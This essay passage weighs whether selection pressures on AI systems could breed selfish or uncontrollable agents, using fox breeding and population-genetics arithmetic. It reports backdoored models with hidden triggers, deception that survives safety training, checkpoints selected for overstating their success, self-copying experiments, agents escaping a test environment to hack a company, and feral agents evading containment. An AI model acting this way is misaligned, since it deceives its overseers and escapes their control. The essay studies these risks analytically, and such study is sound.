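They also show that a developer can discover a trait without having predicted it. Testing happens after a model is trained but before it is released, so it can be enough to keep an unwanted variant off the market. What one team finds can then become part of the stored knowledge that Campbell described. Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that a few hundred benign examples were enough to reverse emergent misalignment in a model.

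Developers' knowledge is therefore uneven, roughly as follows.

| Kind of trait | What developers can predict before training | What they can find afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the training objective | A good deal, from smaller models | Almost everything, by direct measurement |
| Behaviour that training examples target, such as refusing certain requests | The general direction | Much of it, on prompts like those in the tests |
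| Side effects on other behaviour | Little | Only what someone thinks to test |
| Behaviour that needs a rare trigger or long use | Very little | Little, unless testers happen on the right conditions |

Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions too, but only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found the model normal. Ordinary use can expose problems that testing misses. For example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users.

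Designers are best at foreseeing the traits they want and measure, such as accuracy and speed, and worst at foreseeing side effects that appear after deployment, in combinations of tools and users that nobody tried beforehand. If one of those side effects also helps an agent spread, designers will not be correcting for it.

### Effects that nobody tracks

A more radical argument, made on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, holds that no amount of testing could close this gap. It concerns fully autonomous AI, meaning a system that could maintain and replace its own hardware without people. The argument has five steps:

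1. Code stored in the system has effects on the world, and some of these effects influence whether that code persists.
2. What a piece of code does depends on its inputs and on the code around it, so inspecting the code does not reveal all its effects.
3. A system that learns keeps producing new code, and its actions change the world from which its next inputs come.
4. A controller would therefore have to model more interactions than it has the capacity to model.
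5. Code that happens to promote its own persistence will accumulate, whether or not anyone intended it.

Defenders of the argument apply it even to a single AI with no rivals. They say its many parts would wear out and need replacing, and that those parts would form a population. A controller built to correct the system would also need correcting, they add, as would any controller built to correct that one, and so on without end.

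The second step is well supported, because users of present systems keep finding prompts that make models behave in ways their developers tried to prevent. The fifth step is much less secure, because it establishes at most that the selection term is not exactly zero. Yudkowsky's question of how much pressure there is also applies here. Defenders have suggested that human extinction would follow within hundreds of years at most, but they base this partly on extrapolating the growth of energy use and have not calculated a rate of selection.

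Critics reply that error correction could keep the effect negligible. A system can store three copies of its code and settle each disagreement by majority vote. If each copy of a bit is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. An error rate of one in a million then falls to about three in a trillion, and more copies would lower it further. An AI that valued its present goals would have reason to protect them this way. One critic on LessWrong expects selection against such a system to be so weak that its effects might not be measurable within the sun's lifetime.

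Defenders answer that a flipped bit is easy to correct because a reference copy shows what it should have been, whereas a learned behaviour has no reference copy. When a system learns a new way of handling a task, someone has to judge whether the change is an improvement or an error, which requires knowing its effects.

Error correction is convincing protection against accidental changes to a system that has stopped learning. It does not remove a harmful trait that was present when the designers approved the original, because accurate copying preserves that trait too. A majority vote among three copies of Betley's model would have returned the same misaligned answers. A system that continues to learn must change some of its own code, so its designers cannot simply restore the old version whenever the new one differs.

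## How much selection can do in a few model generations

A trait that designers fail to notice may still stay rare, because selection usually needs repeated rounds of copying to make a rare trait common. Critics of the evolutionary argument point out that frontier models have been through few such rounds. This is true of base models, but the number is higher if one counts every release, and higher still if one includes the versions that developers discard before release.

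### Counting the generations

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch lists 23 models from March 2023 to June 2026 as record-setters, with separate records for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and for all other models. Five of the 23 set records only among non-reasoning models, so 18 led overall. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and Epoch scored at 167, brings the number of overall leaders to 19.

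GPT-4 was the top model for about a year. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder, the median lead since February 2024 was about seven weeks.

The 19 leaders represent fewer than 19 generations, because a model that overtakes a rival company's model is not its descendant. OpenAI built 14 of the leaders, Anthropic three and Google two. Many of them also share a base model with an earlier leader. Developers seldom say which ones do, but some cases are clear. OpenAI announced GPT-4o as a new model trained from end to end on text, images and sound. According to Google's model card, Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification of an earlier model. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that the models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 were revisions.

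| What the leading model was | Number | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A new base model | 4 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| A revision on an older base | 4 | GPT-5, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro |
| An existing model given more computing per answer | 2 | o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro |
| Unclear | 9 | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini, o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra |

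The second row is the least certain, because the wording about retraining is The Next Web's own and some outside observers believe GPT-5.2 already had a new base. Astra probably belongs in the first row. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model partly to "big bets across pre-training", the initial training on a very large body of data that produces a base model. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI used more than 100,000 processors in its largest training run so far. Neither account says outright that the base is new.

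On this reading, OpenAI's base models run from GPT-4 through GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 to Astra, which is four successions in three and a half years. Counting from the first GPT in 2018 adds only three more.

New base models are rare partly because they are expensive. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost around $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, the later training that shapes how a model answers and solves problems. From about September 2024, new post-training techniques let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that companies also lacked the computing power to enlarge pre-training while running the experiments that make new models more efficient. Revising an existing base model was a better use of resources, so the number of releases grew faster than the number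 of base models.

The number of releases can grow without any new model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models that four companies released within ten days, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes these two as the same underlying model with different safeguards, and as an upgrade to earlier versions.

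Capability records are also a poor guide to fitness, which depends on how many successors a model has. Llama 2-70B, an open model from Meta, never held the record on Epoch's index, where it scored 113.57, far below GPT-4's 126.19. But anyone could download and modify it, while only OpenAI could build directly on GPT-4's weights. Stability AI modified Llama 2-70B within days to make Stable Beluga 2, which scored 116.79. A full count of generations would therefore have to include many lines of descent that never held a record.

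### How fast an advantage spreads

Suppose that 1% of a population has some variant, so that the odds of picking it at random are 1 to 99. If the variant leaves *w* times as many successors as its rivals, its odds are multiplied by *w* in each generation:

odds after *n* generations = starting odds × *w*ⁿ

At 99% the odds are 99 to 1, so the variant's odds must grow by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. This takes ln 9,801 / ln *w* generations, rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm.

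| Fitness relative to rivals | Generations from 1% to 99% | Share after 4 generations | Share after 18 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 97 | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| 2 times | 14 | 14% | 99.96% |
| 10 times | 4 | 99% | over 99.99% |

OpenAI's line of base models has had four successions, and the overall lead has changed 18 times since GPT-4. If each of these counts as a generation, a 10% advantage achieves little over either four generations or 18, while a tenfold advantage has a large effect within four. A twofold advantage is weak over four generations and overwhelming over 18, so the strength of selection can depend on whether one counts base models or releases.

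How fast a variant spreads also depends on its starting share. If half the population already has the variant, a twofold advantage raises its share to 94% in four generations. Yudkowsky's figure of 768 generations for a gene with a 3% advantage is high partly because his gene starts as a single copy among 100,000.

Large selective advantages are common in software. The Next Web reported that OpenAI planned to retire GPT-5.2 Thinking on 5 June 2026, about six weeks after it released GPT-5.5. After that date, the older model would gain no more users in ChatGPT. But this kind of selection acts on whole models, which customers choose largely for capability and price. Selection for deference depends on how many successors more deferential models have, on average, compared with less deferential ones. A small number of generations rules out a large effect only if that advantage is small, and nobody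 seems to have measured it for frontier models.

The calculation also assumes that the variant already exists, that successors inherit it intact, and that its advantage stays the same as it becomes common. It is therefore a much better description of how the lack of a safeguard might spread than of how a complex new ability might develop.

### The response to selection

Deference, like height, comes in degrees. For traits of this kind breeders predict the change over one generation with the breeder's equation:

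R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the gap between the chosen parents' average and the whole population's average. h², the heritability, is the proportion of that gap that offspring inherit on average. R, the response, is how far the population's average moves. If breeders choose parents who average 15 points above the population and the heritability is 0.4, the next generation will average 6 points more than the last.

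Heritability is close to 1 when people copy an agent exactly, and it could be much lower for a new base model. The equation holds only if nothing except selection changes the average, so it leaves out deliberate redesign, which would go in the transmission term of the Price equation.

S depends on the number of candidates. If their scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 will be 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 will be 3.2 above. Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 1,000 therefore only about doubles the gain.

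Repeated selection can achieve much more than a single round. A developer who makes 50 candidates and keeps the best gains about 2.2 standard deviations. If the developer instead makes ten, builds the next ten from the winner, and continues for five rounds, the total gain is 7.7, provided that successors inherit the whole gain and each round produces as much new variation as the first. With a heritability of 0.3, the five rounds gain only 2.3, little more than the single round of 50. The argument that frontier models have had too few generations for selection to do much is therefore strongest where heritability is also low.

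A long experiment with foxes gives an idea of what strong selection can achieve. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began to breed silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk. His colleague Lyudmila Trut, who took over the work after his death, described the results in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The founders were 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. Testers offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test monthly until the pup was six or seven months old. The researchers usually let no more than 4% or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed. They did not train the foxes, because they wanted any change to come from inheritance.

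By the sixth generation, some fox pups were so eager for human contact that they whimpered for attention and licked their handlers. The researchers added a new top class for them, the "domesticated elite". Elite foxes made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70% to 80% after 30 to 35 generations.

Trut estimated that inheritance explained about 35% of the variation in how the foxes reacted to people. If the breeders had chosen strictly by score, the parents would have been about 1.7 standard deviations above average, and the breeder's equation would predict a gain of 0.6 standard deviations per generation. After four generations at that rate, the average fox would reach a score that fewer than one in a hundred had reached at the start. So a few generations of consistent, severe selection can change a graded trait a good deal. The complete transformation took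 much longer. Between the tenth and twentieth generations, the odds that a pup was elite grew by only about 9% per generation.

The fox experiment supports Boudry and Friederich's view that breeders decide the direction. In 1970 the same institute began breeding a second line for aggression towards people, and those foxes became more aggressive. But the tame line also developed floppy ears, curly tails and patches of white fur, which nobody had selected for. Trut considered these changes correlated responses to selection for tameness.

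### Chance and the habits of founders

In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Lord, Larson and colleagues traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs from the 1920s already showed tame foxes with white patches. At least some of the apparent response to Belyaev's selection may therefore have been present in the founding foxes.

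Founders matter most when there are few lineages, and so does luck. The Moran model, a standard model in population genetics, shows why. At each step one individual makes a copy of itself, and the copy replaces an individual picked at random. If a single new variant has *r* times the fitness of its rivals in a population of *N*, the probability that its descendants eventually take over is

(1 − 1/*r*) / (1 − 1/*r*ᴺ)

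A variant that makes no difference to fitness takes over with probability 1/*N*.

If five companies build frontier models and sometimes copy one another's methods, a new method that makes no difference to fitness has a 20% chance of spreading to all five. A 10% fitness advantage raises that chance to only 24%, and a 10% disadvantage still leaves it at 16%. Among 1,000 independent developers, the neutral method would spread to all of them 0.1% of the time and the better one 9% of the time, while the worse one would practically never do so. A 10% advantage therefore multiplies a method's chances by 1.2 among five companies and by about 90 among 1,000 developers.

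This weakens the prediction that competition will push base models towards selfish traits, at least while the advantages are small. That is little comfort, because chance can make a harmful trait universal as easily as it can remove one. Having few companies also offers little protection against a trait with a large advantage. In the five-company case, a trait with a tenfold advantage has a 90% chance of taking over.

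A few founders can also spread habits that help nobody. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, often identified itself as ChatGPT, which hardly helps a model win customers. The most likely explanation is that its training data contained text written by ChatGPT, which was abundant on the web, though DeepSeek did not confirm this. And since OpenAI made 14 of the 19 leading models, a trait common to the leaders may reflect only how OpenAI works.

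### Selection inside one release

Between two public releases, developers train and reject many versions that outsiders never see. They compare data mixtures in small trial runs, restart large runs that go wrong, and choose among checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights saved during training. Companies rarely publish how many versions they discard, but several have described parts of the process.

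*OPT* (2022) reports that the error of Meta's large language model sometimes rose sharply during training. Meta's researchers then went back to an earlier checkpoint, made the weight adjustments smaller and tried again, abandoning one branch of the model's history for another. DeepSeek reported no such rollbacks for V3, but noted that its stated training cost left out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

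Failures at the largest scale are slow and costly. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had begun a run known as Arrakis in mid-2023, partly to test a new design for the model it then expected to become GPT-5. The run was so slow that OpenAI changed the design, and it trained several smaller models in early 2024 before trying again. Full-sized base models are too expensive for developers to make ten and keep the best, so most of the selection before pre-training acts on small models. A recipe that wins at small scale may do less well at full size, which lowers the heritability in the breeder's equation.

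Post-training is cheaper and allows repeated rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), also by researchers at Meta, describes six rounds. In each one, the researchers typically sampled between 10 and 30 answers to every prompt and used a second model that predicted human preferences to pick the best answer for further training. The answers usually came from the best checkpoint of the previous round. The developers therefore selected among answers six times, and among checkpoints repeatedly, within what the public saw as a single generation.

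Such rounds can do harm that the selection criterion misses. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta trained the model's third post-training version only on answers from the second. The model improved overall but became worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. The team then brought the best answers from all previous rounds back into training.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far selection might move an unmeasured trait. Suppose a developer keeps the best of ten candidates by benchmark score, and this score has a correlation of 0.3 with a tendency to overstate success. On average, the winner will overstate success by 0.46 standard deviations more than the typical candidate (0.3 × 1.54). Six rounds would add up to about 2.8 standard deviations if successors inherited the whole shift and every round renewed the variation. This could happen without anyone wanting it, and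 the public would see it as a change between one release and the next.

Several generations of a model can share one name. OpenAI disclosed in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year of its launch. Epoch's index lists versions of GPT-4o from May, August and November 2024, which scored 128.80, 129.05 and 129.36. Their measured capability barely changed, although users could meet a different personality after each update.

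These hidden rounds of selection make "few generations" a weaker defence than the list of frontier models suggests. They do not weaken the claim that developers control copying, because employees of one company set the criteria and decide which version survives. This is closer to selection on Belyaev's fox farm than to selection in the wild. The danger is that selecting for the developer's criterion also changes other traits, as selecting foxes for tameness may have given them floppy ears.

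### Generations or years

Hendrycks argues that selection depends on the number of generations that pass, not the amount of time. He makes this claim in a story he labels fictional and speculative, in which AIs modify their code hundreds or thousands of times an hour and go through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. Elsewhere he gives the real example of web browsers, whose developers fix faults every week and make larger changes from year to year.

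The odds formula supports him in one respect, since it depends on the number of generations rather than years, but it also depends on the fitness ratio. Four generations at a tenfold advantage change the odds as much as 97 at a 10% advantage, so selection can have a large effect in a few generations.

A second difficulty is that a round of copying counts as a round of selection only if the variants' success has had time to differ. A program can produce a thousand altered agents in an hour, but if their owner takes a month to learn which ones pleased customers, that month contains only one round of selection. The delay depends on the trait, since an agent's speed is apparent within seconds, while a habit of breaking the law may bring profits this week and a fine three years later. When generations are very short, selection therefore favors traits whose benefits appear quickly. This makes Hendrycks's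 example of the agent told not to get caught more worrying, because thousands of rounds might favor profitable lawbreaking before the first penalty arrived.

He also argues that fast development does not undermine inheritance, because each version still resembles the previous one. That resemblance is enough for selection to occur, but, as Yudkowsky argued about corporations, the effects of selection accumulate only while the resemblance lasts. If each new base model keeps half of its predecessor's distinctive traits, a sixteenth of the first model's traits remain after four successions, whereas revisions that each keep 99% leave about 83% after 18. Fast, light revisions are therefore better suited to cumulative selection than slow rebuilding is, which supports Hendrycks's concern about agents more than any concern about base models.

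Calendar time also matters, because many of the checks on selection, such as courts, legislatures and outside auditors, take months or years to respond, however many versions a company produces in the meantime. But a test that a developer runs automatically on every version keeps pace. If a harmful trait's odds grow by 10% per generation and an auditor restores the original mix once a year, the odds grow by 46% between audits with four generations a year, and about 140-fold with 52.

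## Developer control over which systems are copied

When selection is strong, its results depend heavily on who directs it. Belyaev's institute produced both tame and aggressive foxes by choosing different parents. Boudry and Friederich think AI developers have the same kind of control, but their critics doubt that developers can keep it.

### Domestication

Biologists usually define a domesticated species as one whose reproduction people control. Owners decide which animals mate, and so which genes reach the next generation. The definition doesn't require tameness, so it also covers fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich note that house cats are incompletely domesticated at best by this test, since most cats choose their own mates. They apply the same test to AI systems, which count as domesticated as long as people decide which ones to develop, copy, release and withdraw.

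Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder pursues a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people keep and breed the animals they like and change the breed without meaning to. Much of the selection that determines which AI systems are copied is probably unconscious in this sense. An office that keeps whichever assistant its staff enjoy using is selecting for likeability, even if nobody intends to.

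Hendrycks's argument requires selfish variants to leave more successors than their rivals. Boudry and Friederich reply that if customers want obedient systems and developers retrain or delete disobedient ones, selfish variants will leave fewer. Fierce competition need not change this, since products that customers dislike also lose out under competition. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who predicted in 2015 that systems even slightly better at serving people would multiply over generations. Boudry and Friederich accept that all this depends on what customers and regulators reward. They claim only that selfish systems are unlikely to have an advantage while those selection criteria are unrelated or opposed to the ones that operate in the wild.

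AI systems that went feral would copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time or money, but copying alone would not make them evolve. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because they lack a source of variation for selection to act on.

*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how animals and plants become feral, reports that domestication often leaves a species less able to live without people, but that many domesticated species have become feral anyway. Similarly, dependence on data centres that people run may make it harder, but not impossible, for an AI system to go feral.

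### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), Müller and colleagues similarly distinguished breeder scenarios, which people control, from ecosystem scenarios, in which that control erodes.

*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, by Boudry, reviews the examples Müller and colleagues give of breeder and ecosystem scenarios. The breeder examples include genetic algorithms, which date from the 1960s. A program generates many candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, and makes the next batch from the best. Developers now improve prompts and whole models in much the same way. The ecosystem examples include Tierra, a simulated world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, without any person scoring them. Over many generations, Tierra produced parasites, and then parasites of those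 parasites. Müller and colleagues conclude that in such ecosystems even very simple replicators reliably come to cheat, deceive and exploit one another.

Some current methods fall between deliberate design and natural selection. Müller and colleagues think that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, is moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that determine which of its versions have successors.

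Part of the disagreement arises because the two pairs of terms do not quite match. Boudry and Friederich ask whether an intelligent agent makes the selection. Müller and colleagues also ask whether anyone can steer the outcome. If a million people each choose which agent to copy, every choice is deliberate, but no one may be able to change where the population is heading. This is still domestication by Boudry and Friederich's criterion, but close to an ecosystem by that of Müller and colleagues.

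### Open weights and many breeders

A model has open weights when its developer publishes them, as Meta did with Llama 2, so that anyone can download the model, alter it and pass it on. A developer can quickly withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

Müller and colleagues object that the domestication argument assumes centralised control. They write that where copying is easy and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which systems spread, the process "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

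Boudry answers that breeding by many people can still amount to domestication. Medieval crops and the older dog breeds came from the separate and often unconscious choices of thousands of people, without a central programme. He adds that varied tastes make AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type, just as dogs developed in many directions. He and Friederich had made the related point that general-purpose AI has so many uses that it will face many different tests and rules at once.

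This is a good answer to the claim that selection among open models is blind, but it is less reassuring about control, because a harmful variant that one company would have deleted survives if just one person keeps it. Suppose each developer independently has a 0.5% chance of keeping a variant that lacks some safeguard. With 1,000 developers, the chance that at least one keeps it is 99.3% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰). Having many breeders makes a bad trait less likely to become universal but much more likely to survive somewhere. People can tolerate this with dogs because a fighting breed does not replace spaniels and one vicious dog can do only limited damage.

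Variety in users' tastes also offers no protection where users want the same thing. Farmers in several parts of the world independently bred cereals whose seeds stay on the stalk, because these are easier for anyone to harvest. If nearly all users of open models prefer an agent that finishes the job without stopping to ask permission, thousands of separate choices will favor such agents.

A developer can make an AI system more or less open. Hatta (2026) argues that the debates about open-source AI and self-replicating AI converge on the question of what makes an AI system reproducible. Someone with only the weights can copy and fine-tune a model, but would also need the training data and code to rebuild it from scratch. A developer that publishes only the weights therefore gives up control over copies and modified versions but keeps some control over who can make a comparable base model.

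### What later users select for

Müller and colleagues also note that selection acts at several stages of a system's life. A developer may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement or for getting past filters, and attackers may select for offensive ability. This later selection could bring back traits that the developer bred out.

Boudry accepts that this may happen but denies that it is blind evolution, because the people who breed such systems want the results they get. He compares them to tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be addictive. The harm came from the pursuit of profit, he argues, and calling the cigarettes selfish would explain nothing. Müller and colleagues had suggested that it can be unclear who controls whom, as when people bred cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicant. Boudry thinks this only repeats the metaphor of the selfish gene.

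His reply matters for choosing a remedy, since a regulator can fine a company but not an evolutionary process. But the trait is no less likely to spread. If an agent spreads because it keeps lonely people talking until three in the morning, it gains successors by harming those people, which makes it selfish in the sense used in this debate. The tobacco example also counts against the reassuring view that human control, as in domestication, keeps the result safe, because cigarettes killed millions of people while manufacturers controlled every stage of production.

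Domestication works well for dog owners partly because an aggressive dog often bites the person who decides whether it will breed. With AI, the person harmed may not be the person who decides which systems are copied. A platform does not suffer when its users lose sleep, and a criminal does not suffer when his AI agent commits fraud. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) allows for this when it describes tame AI as serving humanity "or, at least, whoever owns the machine".

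Selection by people can also be nearly blind, as in what Darwin called unconscious selection. For example, if a platform's software keeps whichever agent holds users' attention longest, its operators have chosen the measure but may not know which trait produces the high score. The trait could be wit, flattery or a habit of picking quarrels.

### Breeding for ability

Animal breeders have usually selected for traits such as coat colour or the taste of milk, which do not affect how easily people can control the animal. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive ability. Müller and colleagues argue that this is more dangerous because it means "closing the very gap that enables human control".

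Their account of breeding is slightly oversimplified, because breeders have also selected directly for tameness. Szathmáry's own institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, notes in its summary *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that thousands of years of breeding made domesticated species more controllable. The objection therefore has to rest on a link between ability and controllability in AI, rather than on the history of cattle breeding.

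In Boudry's view, intelligence does not bring with it a desire for dominance or self-preservation. He thinks such a desire has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Developers have selected chess programs for greater ability for decades, and the programs now far outplay the best human players but are no harder to control.

Chess programs show that ability in one domain need not bring a wish to escape, but they are a poor guide to agents that run code and use the internet, because playing better chess gives a program no new way to act outside the game. For a general agent, the skill that gets it past a software fault may also get it past a restriction. In *What Does AI Want?*, a reader of Boudry raised the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Agents can do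 this without any drive to survive or reproduce. Boudry mainly discusses what AI systems might want, whereas Müller and colleagues also worry about what those systems will be able to do.

Even if ability and controllability are linked, breeders can select for both. Suppose that a developer makes ten candidates, keeps the one with the highest score, and calculates the score as

score = ability + *b* × tested controllability

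where *b* is the weight the developer gives to control. Suppose also that ability and controllability have a correlation of −0.5 and that successors inherit the whole change. The table gives the average change in one round, in standard deviations. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Weight on control (*b*) | Correlation of test with true controllability | Change in ability | Change in controllability |
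|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | +1.54 | −0.77 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +1.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.94 | 0 |

If a developer ignores controllability when choosing which systems to copy, it falls considerably. A developer with a perfect test of controllability can hold it steady by giving up 13% of the possible gain in ability. This rises to 39% if the test's correlation with controllability is only 0.5. A test that is uncorrelated with controllability doesn't help, however much weight the developer gives it.

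A link between the two traits does not make domestication impossible, but it means developers must give up some utility to keep control, and they must give up more as testing gets worse. In their July 2026 reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between utility and controllability. How much utility developers are willing to give up depends partly on what their rivals do.

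### What breeders can see

The July reply adds that evaluation of complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic". An organism's phenotype is its observable characteristics, as opposed to its genes. Developers who cannot read a model's dispositions from its weights must judge it by its behaviour, and may miss rare, catastrophic failures.

Boudry responds that breeders have nearly always worked this way. For thousands of years they selected dogs by looking at them and knew nothing of genetics or embryology. He and Friederich had already conceded that AI engineering might return to selecting without understanding, and he grants that this carries some risk.

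The history of breeding supports him for traits that appear often. An owner can choose not to breed a dog that growls every day without knowing any genetics. Rare failures are harder to select against because tests seldom reveal them. Suppose that a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, but 100 million tasks after release would produce about 100 such failures. The tests would also rarely help the developer select a safer model that fails only once in ten million tasks, because both models would almost always pass every test.

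Copying also makes a rare failure worse. Thousands of copies of a model share the same weakness, whereas two dogs of the same breed differ in temperament and experience. If many copies encounter an unusual situation that triggers the weakness on the same day, they could all fail.

Hidden behaviour is a harder problem than rare behaviour. Müller and colleagues argue that current models already show deceptive skill and can retain hidden triggers through ordinary safety training, so the people selecting systems have difficulty telling which are safe. Boudry replies that much of the apparent deception comes from models continuing a story, because they learned from human writing and will produce what a rogue AI would say when given a scenario about one. He adds that developers retrain models when they find deception, so deception reduces fitness. A Darwinian account would need deceptive agents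 to outcompete honest ones over many generations.

He and Friederich had also argued that an AI hiding its selfishness to avoid deletion must already be selfish, so the hiding cannot explain how it became selfish.

A trait can arise by accident in training and survive because developers don't notice it. Betley and colleagues trained a model that misbehaved only when its prompt contained a particular phrase, so it would have passed most tests. Retraining selects against deception that testers catch but not deception they miss, so it may make models better at hiding deception as well as more honest.

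Boudry also argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its propagation does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. But selection can favour deception whenever deceptive variants are copied more often, as Boudry recognises in discussing moths whose wing patterns deceive predators. If a training checkpoint overstates how well it completed a task and the evaluator believes it, that checkpoint is more likely to become the basis for the next. The exchange does not settle whether this happens often enough to matter, which depends on how developers score their models.

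### Replication outside human control

Both sides accept that uncontrolled replication with variation and competition would be dangerous. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. He thinks some systems will probably go feral one day, by accident or because somebody wants them to.

Neither side thinks the danger requires superhuman intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, manipulates mammals. *Robot Evolution*, a paper on the ethics of evolving physical robots, argues that animal-level intelligence could be enough for serious harm, especially if many robots cooperated. Replication matters more than intelligence. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book*, an essay from a biologist's point of view, holds that computers cannot evolve into humanity's successors unless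 they learn to replicate entirely without human help and keep improving at it.

Müller and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. They regard this copying as a possible route to an ecosystem, but not yet as a product of evolution.

They also warn that trying to contain such systems could make them harder to contain. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Similarly, any imperfect control over evolving AI would favour the systems that evade it. They conclude that human control over AI reproduction must be centralised and complete.

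Boudry agrees about the selection pressure but expects an arms race with no final winner. Computer virus writers and antivirus companies have fought for decades without either side winning, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He also expects docile AI systems to help hunt feral ones. The exception to this stalemate would be an AI that improved itself too fast for anyone to respond, which he considers very implausible. He acknowledges that humans drove several large animal species to extinction, but says those animals had no intelligent allies, while people would have domesticated AI to help them.

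Suppose each attempt to remove feral agents deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of a variant that is harder to find. Of every 100 copies of each, one ordinary copy and ten copies of the variant survive, so the ratio of variant to ordinary copies rises tenfold. Selection therefore favors the variant, but whether its numbers recover depends on how quickly the survivors multiply before the next attempt.

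| Copies each survivor becomes | Ordinary agents after each full cycle | Harder-to-find variant after each full cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% of previous number | 50% of previous number |
| 20 | 20% of previous number | 200% of previous number |

Containment favours the variant in both cases. In the first, it still eliminates both kinds, provided that no even more elusive variant appears. In the second, the variant doubles every cycle. Containment can therefore be imperfect, but it must remove copies faster than the hardest-to-find survivors can replace them. Vaccination eliminated smallpox without reaching everyone, because each case came to cause fewer than one new case on average. Boudry notes that smallpox is the only infectious human disease that people have eradicated.

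His comparison with computer viruses is weaker than it looks. Some viruses alter their own code, but most do not evolve, as he and Friederich say, and people write the new versions. The history of these viruses is therefore mostly a contest between human programmers. An arms race that nobody wins can also do great harm. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria have not destroyed humanity, but they kill hospital patients every year.

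A reader of Boudry's *Brooms* essay offered a more hopeful comparison with feral dogs, which descend from domesticated ones and are still more likely to lick people than to bite them. Feral AI systems might also inherit the docility their developers gave them. Accurate copying would help preserve it, but only in lineages where docility did not slow replication.

### How close and how cautious

Müller and colleagues asked in April whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with hundreds of millions of years of selection in the wild, while people have controlled AI evolution throughout its history. In July, Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread the comparison, which was about prevention. They argued that people had known the possible routes to a new animal-borne disease and could have regulated them more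 strictly. Boudry doubted that anybody had known all the routes, and thought it would be just as hard to predict which feral AI systems would cause trouble.

That last point could be a reason for caution as easily as for reassurance. If nobody can list the dangerous variants in advance, controlling replication in general becomes more attractive than controlling particular variants.

The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues hold that because the range of expert opinion includes the collapse of human society, governments should plan for the worst outcome in that range. Boudry replies that the precautionary principle tends to leave out what people lose by going without a technology. He blames the principle for deaths from air pollution where countries avoided nuclear power, and for pauses in the use of the AstraZeneca vaccine during the pandemic.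 But he does not reject all precaution, and mentions with some sympathy the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's narrower "anti-catastrophe principle", for technologies whose risks are truly severe and irreversible.

The two sides disagree less about practice than about philosophy. Both want a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which would have few drawbacks. Complete central control over AI reproduction would have far greater drawbacks, since it is hard to see how anyone could publish open weights under it.

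### Measurable thresholds

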